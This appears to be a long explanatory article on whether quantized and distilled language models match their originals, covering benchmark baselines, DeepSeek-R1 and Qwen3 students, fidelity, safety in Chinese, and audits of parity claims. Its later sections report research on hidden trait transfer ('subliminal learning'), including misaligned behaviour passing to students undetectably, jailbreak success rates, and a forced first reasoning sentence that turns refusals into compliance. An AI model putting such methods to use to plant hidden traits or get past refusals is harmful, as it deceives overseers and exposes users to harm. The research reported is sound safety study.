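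Converting these models to BF16 is easy but doesn't recover a higher-precision original. Moonshot suggests unpacking the INT4 weights of K2 Thinking for anyone who needs higher precision. A stored weight of 3 with a scale of 0.1 unpacks to 0.3, whether the precise weight was 0.26 or 0.34. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) notes that most fine-tuning examples use BF16 copies of gpt-oss, which have the same limitation. Comparing an unpacked copy with the 4-bit release can reveal a software fault, but not how much quality was lost to rounding.

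Even the unrounded weights from QAT would be a poor baseline. In the slime and SGLang experiments, a model trained with simulated INT4 rounding showed a larger gap between its outputs in training and in inference when inference ran in BF16. LMSYS explains that the weights had adapted to compensate for the rounding, so the compensation caused errors without it. A fair baseline would be a second model trained the same way on the same data but without rounding, which is expensive at this scale.

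The scores therefore show how well these models perform, but not how much performance they lost to low precision. This may not matter to someone choosing between models, because the scores apply to the version they will run. Safety test results also apply to that version, as long as the developer tested the 4-bit model. But outsiders can't check a claim that the training was lossless, or tell whether the rounding caused a weakness in a particular language.

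When someone quantizes a model that was already published in 4-bit form, the published version becomes the baseline. The company VESSL made *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* by converting K3's experts from MXFP4 to INT4, with one scale for every 128 weights instead of every 32. It compared the copy's scores with those published for K3.

| Test | Published K3 | VESSL's copy | Difference | VESSL's error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
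| GPQA-Diamond | 93.5 | 92.9 | −0.6 | ±3.6 |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 81.6 | 80.3 | −1.3 | ±1.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 74.7 | 82.0 | +7.3 | ±7.7 |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 56.9 | −1.8 | ±5.8 |

All four differences fall within the error ranges, but the ranges are so wide that a loss of several points could go undetected. They also cover only the uncertainty in the copy's score, not in the published one. VESSL acknowledges that its test setup differed from the one used for the published scores, and warns against reading the 7.3-point gain as an improvement. At best, the comparison measures the loss from the second rounding, because the baseline already includes any loss from the first.

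## Distilled models and their teachers on benchmarks

A distilled student is usually much smaller than its teacher, so matching the original is harder with distillation than with quantization. Developers were claiming near-matches by 2019, when Sanh, Debut and colleagues introduced DistilBERT, which has 40% fewer weights than its teacher, Google's language model BERT. They reported that it kept 97% of BERT's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Both models trained on examples of each task before the test, so the 97% measures how well DistilBERT could learn those tasks, not how closely it behaved like BERT.

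Similar claims about chat models followed in 2023, when several groups trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, used GPT-4 as the judge and put their model's quality at 90% of ChatGPT's.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. About 70 paid raters compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good or better.

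The 70% is hard to interpret because it includes ties. Two equally good models that tied on 40% of prompts would each win 30%, so each would be "as good or better" 70% of the time. The same figure would mean that raters preferred the imitator if fewer than 40% of prompts were ties, and ChatGPT if more were. The prompts also excluded code and non-English languages because the raters could not check them reliably.

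Results were much less favourable on tests with known answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both models worse at factual questions. Training on about 6,000 examples in the style of the test closed 64% of the gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT on these questions. As more conversations were added, raters' scores soon levelled off, and scores on factual questions, academic knowledge and coding stayed flat or fell. Starting from a larger model raised these scores.

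The raters probably missed the errors because the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, an imitator trained on 150 million tokens also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. In one example, the imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method was well organized and sounded confident but was completely wrong.

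These results show that general imitation failed with weak starting models and modest amounts of data. They don't rule out success with better models, more data or a narrower aim.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek's six R1 distillations, whose quantized copies appeared in the tests of reasoning models, had all three advantages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students were trained on about 800,000 samples averaging 5,400 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used. Three-quarters of the samples were mathematics or code, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers for the reasoning samples. It did not train the students with reinforcement learning, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

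The table gives the scores DeepSeek itself reported, with recovery against R1 in brackets. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for each token.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 (36%) | 83.9 (86%) | 33.8 (47%) | 16.9 (26%) |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 (70%) | 92.8 (95%) | 49.1 (69%) | 37.6 (57%) |
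| Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 (63%) | 89.1 (92%) | 49.0 (69%) | 39.6 (60%) |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 (87%) | 93.9 (97%) | 59.1 (83%) | 53.1 (81%) |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 (91%) | 94.3 (97%) | 62.1 (87%) | 57.2 (87%) |
| Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 (88%) | 94.5 (97%) | 65.2 (91%) | 57.5 (87%) |

None of the students matched R1 on any of the four tests. The gap is smallest on MATH-500, which is easy enough that even the 7B student scored 93. The 1.5B student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% in programming, so a developer could truthfully report very different results by choosing the test. It also kept 47% of R1's score on GPQA-Diamond, but this overstates how much ability it retained, because guessing among four options would earn 25 points. Counting only points above that level, it kept 19%.

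### One student, six comparisons

How good the 32B student looks depends on which model it is compared with. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the student's starting point as Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model without chat training. A practical substitute for comparison is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat model Alibaba made from the same pretrained model. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives its scores on the same tests. The table shows how many points the student leads or trails by.

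| Compared with | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the finished teacher | −7.2 | −3.0 | −9.4 |
| R1-Dev2, an earlier version of R1 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +53.8 | +9.7 | +12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning by DeepSeek | +25.6 | +2.7 | +7.1 |
| QwQ-32B | −6.9 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | +63.3 | +19.7 | +12.2 |

The gain over the ordinary chat model is very large, and it is similar for the other students with a comparable chat model. On AIME 2024, the 14B Qwen student scored 54.5 points higher than its chat counterpart, and the 8B Llama student scored 44.1 points higher. These differences only approximate the gains over the starting models, because the chat models had training of their own.

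The reasoning samples in the students' training data came from a version of R1 saved after the first stage of reinforcement learning, apparently R1-Dev2, and many of the other samples came from the data for an older model, DeepSeek-V3. None of the training data came from the finished R1. On AIME 2024, the 32B student's recovery is 91% against the finished R1 but 98% against R1-Dev2. The 98% figure better measures how much of its source model's ability the student acquired, although filtering for correct answers made the training text better than R1-Dev2's average output. The 91% figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to replace R1.

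DeepSeek compared its students mainly with models that don't reason at length. It said the 1.5B student remarkably outperformed "the best closed-source models" in mathematics, referring to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 79.2 on AIME 2024, while the student scored 28.9. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o beat the student by 16 points on both GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

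### Other tests and other ways of counting

DeepSeek reported its students' scores only on reasoning tests. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 32B student scored 72.5 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, compared with 83.3 for R1 and 79.5 for the ordinary Qwen chat model. On Arena-Hard, which uses open-ended prompts, the student scored 60.8, compared with 92.3 for R1 and 74.5 for the Qwen chat model. Distillation therefore produced a worse general assistant than Alibaba's usual training did. One likely reason is that the students never got R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, which raised R1's Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3.

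Recovery was also lower on AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had released the students. In Alibaba's report, R1 scored 70.0 on it, 9.8 points less than on AIME 2024, while the 32B student fell by 23 points to 49.6. Its recovery dropped from 91% to 71%, and the 14B student's from 87% to 64%. Small models may lose more accuracy on harder problems, or the models may have been trained on versions of the 2024 problems. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with its tests, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases.

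The gap can also disappear when each model gets many attempts at a problem and only its most common answer is scored. On AIME 2024, the 70B student and R1 both score 86.7% this way, or 26 of 30 problems. With single attempts, the student scores 70.0% and R1 scores 79.8%. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a reasoning score describes the whole system, including the prompt, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping, rather than the weights alone. A claim of parity based on the most common answer would hold only for users who can run the student many times on each problem.

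### Distillation or reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without distillation. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 for the distilled model. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still produce worse results than distillation. But QwQ-32B, also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.5, so DeepSeek's run did not reach the limit for models of that size.

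Alibaba made a more direct comparison with Qwen3-8B. It first trained the model on answers generated by larger Qwen3 models. It then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. It used only mathematics and coding prompts for both copies.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
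|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave higher scores on every test and took 1,800 hours of processor time, a tenth as much. This saves time for a developer that already has a good teacher model, but the 1,800 hours do not include training one. Alibaba trained its largest models in four stages, including two of reinforcement learning, before using them as teachers for the smaller ones.

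Alibaba also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The distilled model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 90.0% for both the model before this stage and the model trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, it solved 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for the other two models. Each gain is one problem out of 30, which is very weak evidence.

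### How close the Qwen3 students came

Alibaba used this two-phase distillation for six Qwen3 models, with either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. The table shows their scores with reasoning switched on.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B-A22B (teacher) | 81.5 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 95.6 | 83.4 |
| 32B (teacher) | 72.9 | 68.4 | 65.7 | 93.8 | 85.0 |
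| 30B-A3B | 70.9 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 91.0 | 86.5 |
| 14B | 70.4 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 91.7 | 85.4 |
| 8B | 67.3 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
| 4B | 65.6 | 55.9 | 54.2 | 76.6 | 81.9 |
| 1.7B | 36.8 | 40.1 | 33.2 | 43.1 | 72.5 |
| 0.6B | 15.1 | 27.9 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 59.2 |

The 14B and 30B-A3B students came much closer to the 32B teacher than R1's students came to R1. The 14B student recovered between 94% and 100% of the 32B model's score on all five tests, and 86% of the 235B model's score on AIME 2025. The match with the 32B teacher is close partly because the 14B student is nearly half its size, while R1 has about 21 times as many weights as its 32B student. Below 4B, scores fell steeply on every test except IFEval.

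Alibaba cites its small models' lead over other open models of similar or larger size as proof that its distillation works. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 65.6 on AIME 2025, 16 points more than a Qwen2.5-32B model distilled from R1, though it scored 6 points less on GPQA-Diamond. A better starting model doesn't seem to explain the AIME lead, because the pretrained Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower on a general mathematics test than the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B (54.1 against 57.7). But the two students had different teachers and training prompts, so the lead doesn't show that the distillation method made the difference.

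### Students that pass their teachers

Training on the student's own attempts has since become common. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for Alibaba's small image-reading models. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) adds a reference model to on-policy distillation in an attempt to go beyond imitation. The reference model can be the student's starting point or the teacher before reinforcement learning. The paper's experiments include training 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 students with a 30B teacher.

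*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6B student trained with the paper's method eventually outscored its 8B teacher on Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The teacher, which had already been trained on these puzzles through reinforcement learning, solved 64.5% of them. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's score collapsed midway through training, then recovered but stayed below the teacher's.

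The same method raised a 1.7B student from 10.0 to above 41 on AIME 2024 within 150 training steps, while reinforcement learning had reached only about 25 by then. But Alibaba's released Qwen3-1.7B already scores 48.3 on this test when it reasons at length and 13.4 when it doesn't. The student's starting score is close to the lower figure, so much of the gain may reflect a return to longer reasoning rather than new ability.

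A small model can beat its larger teacher on a narrow task that both were trained on. It is then a good replacement for the teacher on that task, but some of its answers must differ from the teacher's.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of questions on which the student gives the same answer as its teacher, whether or not the answer is right. As with quantized copies, benchmark scores alone are weak evidence of it. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 scored 71.5% and its 32B student 62.1%. With those scores, the two could agree on as few as 33.6% of the questions, if their correct answers overlap as little as possible, or as many as 90.6%, if the student gets right only questions that R1 also gets right.

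In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) examined how closely students match their teachers, mostly with image classifiers. They found that students could score well while often disagreeing with their teachers, even when they were large enough to copy them exactly. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of training, which failed to find weights that would reproduce the teacher. Students that agreed more closely with their teachers were not always more accurate.

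There is at least as much reason to expect distilled language models to disagree with their teachers. DeepSeek kept only correct answers in its reasoning data, so the data did not train its students to repeat R1's mistakes. On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, but a much smaller model may be unable to reproduce them. In the tests by Kübler and colleagues, the pruned and distilled Llama lost only 2.6 points but had a flip rate of 21%, far above that of a typical quantized copy.

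A fair test of fidelity would also measure how often the teacher gives the same answer twice. Gudibande and colleagues did this for wording. On a measure of shared words, two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt scored 49.2. Compared with ChatGPT's answer, the original LLaMA's scored 19.5 and that of a LLaMA model trained to imitate ChatGPT scored 42.5. The imitator closed about three-quarters of the gap in wording but became no better at answering factual questions. A useful fidelity test therefore has to compare the content of the answers, question by question.

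## Distilled models outside their training examples

A student model learns from the examples its developer chooses, and many different models can fit the same examples. Suppose a teacher squares numbers, and the examples show it turning 0 into 0 and 1 into 1. A student that repeats its input fits both examples, but it turns 3 into 3 instead of 9. Language models train on far more examples, but a student can still differ from its teacher on subjects and requests that those examples barely cover.

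DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 mostly on mathematics and code. Few of the training examples probably required recalling obscure facts or reading very long documents, so on those tasks the distilled models depend mostly on their starting models' existing abilities. Distillation can also weaken skills that the training examples don't use. For example, factual recall got worse in the LLaMA models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on general ChatGPT conversations.

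A smaller student also has less capacity to store facts than its teacher. It may learn to answer questions about dates with a specific year, as its teacher does, without learning the correct years, so some of the years it gives will be made up. The student can also copy its teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy. If a teacher expresses 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right, a student that is equally confident but gets only 60 right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

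Finally, a student may miss parts of its teacher's training, as R1's students missed its last stage of reinforcement learning.

### Predicting a program's slowest inputs

Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, tested the R1 students on a task far from ordinary mathematics problems. The model has to describe which inputs make a program run slowest. For example, a simple version of the sorting program QuickSort is slowest when its input is already in order, so for three numbers the answer is

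in0 ≤ in1 and in1 ≤ in2 and in0 ≤ in2

Software can work out such conditions for small inputs by checking every path through the program. But the number of paths can double with each extra item, reaching about a billion at 30 items. Koh and colleagues therefore showed models the conditions for several small inputs and asked for the condition for a larger input of up to 30 items. The test had 671 questions from 20 Java programs. A logic solver checked whether each answer was equivalent to the correct one, and answers with invalid syntax counted as wrong.

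| Size | R1 student | Qwen2.5 chat model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17.1% | 23.2% | −6.1 |
| 14B | 36.1% | 46.6% | −10.5 |
| 32B | 50.8% | 69.9% | −19.1 |

Each score is an average of three runs, which varied by only about 2 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gaps at 14B and 32B. The 7B comparison is less direct because DeepSeek built that student on a Qwen model specialized in mathematics.

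Koh and colleagues think the students did badly because R1's own training did not focus on writing long logical formulas, so the students learned little about the task from R1's examples. They also suggest that distillation encourages rote imitation. They tested neither explanation and did not run R1 itself on the task.

It isn't clear that distillation made the models worse, because the 14B and 32B students started from pretrained Qwen models without chat training. That training may have given Alibaba's own chat versions an ability the students never gained, such as following a strict answer format. Scores for those pretrained models would help show whether the students lost an ability or never had it.

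OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 88.4%, so reasoning at length doesn't prevent a model from doing well. Koh and colleagues also trained a 3B Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 17,700 similar problems. It scored 41.1%, compared with 9.8% for the ordinary 3B chat model, and beat the 14B model distilled from R1. Training on similar problems therefore seems to matter more here than model size.

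### Refusals and safety in Chinese

R1's later reinforcement learning used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that DeepSeek documents no such safety training for the distilled models. The reasoning samples used to train those models were generated before this stage, so they could not pass on its effects. However, the samples from DeepSeek-V3's data may have included some refusals.

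R1 itself is not a high standard for safety. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 attacks on R1 succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom tested the six students in Chinese. One task used multiple-choice questions to check whether a model could identify risky content, such as discrimination or infringement of rights. The other used risky questions that a model should refuse to answer. The table compares each student with a related chat model.

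| Student | Risks identified: chat model → student | Questions refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama-8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
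| Llama-70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally reduced safety. The clearest loss was in identifying discrimination, where all six students scored 2 to 25 points below their chat models. Most of the changes in refusals could be chance, because the percentages imply a test of 463 questions, which gives each difference a standard error of roughly 3 points. A stricter measure counts only replies that handle the question responsibly, for example by offering positive guidance. On that measure, the average fell from 55.6% to 50.7%, and the 7B and 14B students each scored 13 points lower.

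Some students did better than their chat models. The 8B Llama student gained 7 points in identifying risks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese text in its distillation data, since Llama had seen little Chinese before. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Four of the six students also gave fewer harmful replies.

As in the test of program inputs, most of these chat models were not the students' starting points. The exception is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which DeepSeek used to make its 70B student. The student identified fewer risks than that model, but it refused slightly more questions and gave half as many harmful replies. The safety results were therefore mixed in the only before-and-after comparison.

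Zhang and colleagues then trained the students on about 50,000 more samples, a mixture of safety instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The table shows averages for all six.

| Measure | Chat models | Students | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responsible replies | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful replies | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

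(The paper's text gives an 18.39% rise in refusals for the six students and R1 together, but its own table shows 8.39 points.)

The safety training more than made up for the average losses. It lowered programming scores by 0.3 to 4.1 points and MATH-500 scores by up to 3.1 points, while the 14B student gained 5 points on GPQA. The training covered some of the same areas as the test, such as discrimination, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of risk. The tests also didn't measure whether the models had started to refuse harmless questions.

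### The same student with different teachers

Developers can also restore refusals by distilling them from a second teacher, and the choice of teacher makes a large difference. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) compared three teachers for the 7B Qwen student of R1: DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the student itself. In each of the 1,000 training examples, a teacher analysed a harmful prompt and then refused it. The table shows how often harmful prompts succeeded, so lower is better, except in the last column.

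| Teacher | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 79.8% | 67.1% | 54.2% | 65.8% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.3% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 17.3% | 25.8% | 9.6% | 84.4% |
| The student itself | 76.8% | 60.7% | 53.5% | 57.3% | 80.5% |

Before the training, harmful prompts succeeded an average of 67% of the time across the four safety tests. This fell to 7% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and 26% with Qwen3-235B, but only to 62% when the student taught itself. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger teachers better explain why a prompt is harmful.

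DeepSeek-V3.2 may have been the best teacher partly because the student had already learned to reason from another DeepSeek model. Shen and colleagues suggest that such students adapt more easily to a DeepSeek teacher's style. Repeating the comparison with a Qwen3 student would help separate this effect from the teacher's strength. GSM8K contains only mathematics problems, so it can't show whether a student became too cautious.

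### Habits that two students share

Models distilled from the same teacher may also share behaviors that nobody intended to train. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied requests that an 8B Llama model distilled from R1 sometimes refused and sometimes answered. They found that the first sentence of the model's reasoning often determined whether it refused. They then made the model start with a chosen sentence, let it finish 15 times, and scored the replies from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

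On a request about identity theft, a first sentence saying that "someone is asking me" led to an average score of 0.00, while one beginning "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" led to 0.98. The same two sentences led to similar scores in R1's 7B Qwen student, 0.13 and 1.00, but another opening led to 0.18 in one model and 0.58 in the other.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students may have inherited the pattern from R1. But other models might also be more likely to comply after an opening that treats the request as their own problem. Trying the same sentences on students of a different teacher would show whether the pattern comes from R1.

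### Subliminal learning

There is stronger evidence that students can inherit traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure and repeated part of it:

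1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. A student made from the same starting model trains on 10,000 of the lists, without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student whose teacher had no such instruction.

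In many cases, students named the teacher's animal more often than the control did. Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student, and that traits could be passed on through code and written reasoning as well as through numbers.

A shared starting model could have this effect because the same weights influence many different outputs. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, that starts at 1. It gives 2w when asked for a number, and its liking for owls is 3w. Increasing the teacher's liking for owls raises its weight to 1.1, so its number becomes 2.2. A student that starts at 1 and learns to output 2.2 also ends up with a weight of 1.1, and its liking for owls rises from 3 to 3.3. In a model with a different starting point, separate weights might control numbers and owls, so training on numbers would not change its liking for owls. Real models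 are far more complicated, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a similar theory from Cloud and colleagues, in which learning from the teacher's outputs, under certain conditions, moves the student's weights in the same general direction as the teacher's weights moved.

The effect can be very large. When van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, a Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teachers that favoured those animals. The effect was also weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's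 own, so a test for only the teacher's trait can miss it.

The effect also depends on the training method and the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so it doesn't occur only with LoRA.

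*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also removed the signal. But Tang and colleagues found that data that matched only how often the teacher used each number preserved 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5–36% in larger OLMo models. The signal may therefore take different forms in different models.

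### Transfer between different starting models

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with independent starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, for cats, dogs or tigers.

Tang and colleagues searched more widely, using many combinations of training settings. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The table gives some of their results, mostly for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

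| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't strictly need to start from the same model, but the effect is usually much weaker when they don't. R1 is a DeepSeek model and its students began as Qwen and Llama models, so this research gives little reason to expect strong transfer through meaningless data. However, Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even though researchers had removed explicit references to those preferences.

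Subliminal learning also makes it hard to judge a student by inspecting its training data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists from a teacher model that preferred pandas from ordinary lists. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. A more powerful classifier might do better, but reading the lists would probably not reveal the preference.

Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's preference for an animal also passes to the student through on-policy distillation, the method Alibaba used for its smaller Qwen3 models, even when the researchers screened the student's text for the animal and related words. The student needed less training to pick up the preference this way than from number lists. When the researchers also left 43 animal-name tokens out of the training calculation, the effect fell sharply but did not disappear. Developers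 who use this method therefore can't assume that keeping a subject out of the training text will stop the student from learning the teacher's preferences about it.

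## How developers support claims of parity

A developer that releases a quantized or distilled model usually picks the tests, runs them and decides how to describe the results. In August 2026, Singh published an audit of such descriptions. He searched method papers, official model cards (the pages that accompany published models), and vendors' documentation and blogs about software for running models. He collected statements that a compressed model did as well as its original on benchmarks, or negligibly worse, if they used a phrase from a fixed list, such as "near-lossless", or reported a recovery of at least 98%.

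Singh found 17 claims, of which seven were in papers, seven on model cards or developers' blogs, and three in vendor documents. The papers include those that introduced GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, and two on pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. Singh's rules required a claim to appear in prose or a table caption, but a language model had made up one of the quotations from a number in a table. Removing it left 16 claims.

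### What the sources left out

None of the 16 sources set an equivalence margin in advance. Ten made their claim only in words, such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was always a test result, such as a recovery percentage. Readers can't tell from a reported recovery of 99% whether the developer would have dropped the claim at 97%.

Singh also searched the full text of every source for language about tolerances. The closest he found was a document in which a vendor declined to set one because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

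No source released item-level results (the outcome for each question) for the tests behind its claim. Without them, nobody outside the company can count flips or run a paired test. Three Red Hat cards came closest, with item-level results for Arena-Hard, Leaderboard V2 and HumanEval, but the claims Singh audited rested on Leaderboard V1. A file of item-level results for a few thousand questions takes up only a few megabytes.

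Singh could not assess five of the claims numerically. The *LLM.int8()* paper and Meta's announcement of its quantized Llama models showed their main evidence in charts without readable numbers. The documentation for FP8 in vLLM gave a score on 250 questions but no baseline, and a vLLM blog post on the FP8 cache gave its comparison only in a figure. The AWQ paper's claim was about image captions, which get a graded score, and Singh's method is limited to answers that are either right or wrong.

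### Most of the evaluations were large enough

Ten of the 11 claims that Singh could assess were based on enough questions to test for parity within 2 points. The table gives four examples, each with a range for the number of questions needed, from a fairly low flip rate to a fairly high one.

| Source | Questions used | Questions needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat, Llama-3.1-8B in INT4 | 42,701 | 742 | 371–1,052 |
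| SmoothQuant paper | 18,300 | 866 | 619–1,237 |
| SparseGPT paper | 12,410 | 1,841 | 932–6,046 |
| GPTQ paper | 1,838 | 2,010 | 1,364–4,328 |

The GPTQ paper is an uncertain exception. Singh assumed a flip rate of 13%, but the paper's 1,838 questions would be enough if the true rate were below 11.9%. The rate was below that level in 345 of the 792 public test records he used for the estimate.

With the stricter factor of 8.56 in Singh's formula, the ten evaluations are still large enough at every flip rate in his ranges, but the GPTQ paper's evaluation is too small even at the lowest. The Red Hat count probably includes MMLU twice, because it exceeds the count for another Red Hat card by 14,042, exactly the number of questions in MMLU. Even without the repeats, there are far more questions than the test requires.

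A large evaluation doesn't by itself show that a copy matches its original, because it can still reveal a loss. On some of these cards, though, the scores support the claim. Red Hat's FP8 copy of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 73.44, against 73.79 for the original. If 4.8% of answers flipped, as Singh estimates, and every question counted equally, the 90% interval for the loss would be about 0.1 to 0.6 points. The loss would be real but very small, well within a 2-point margin.

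Singh criticizes the claims because readers can't check them. He did not find any to be false, and he thinks several are very probably correct.

### Limits of the audit

Singh worked alone, using two language-model sessions to extract the details of each claim and settling any disagreements between them himself. The second session had no access to the first one's results, but Singh acknowledges that both could make the same mistakes.

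Singh's headline count of evaluations that were too small went from one to five, then to four, and finally back to one. He reported the count of four publicly for ten days. For the higher counts, he used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin. He withdrew them because no source had set a margin. Whether an evaluation is judged large enough can therefore depend heavily on a margin that its developer never chose.

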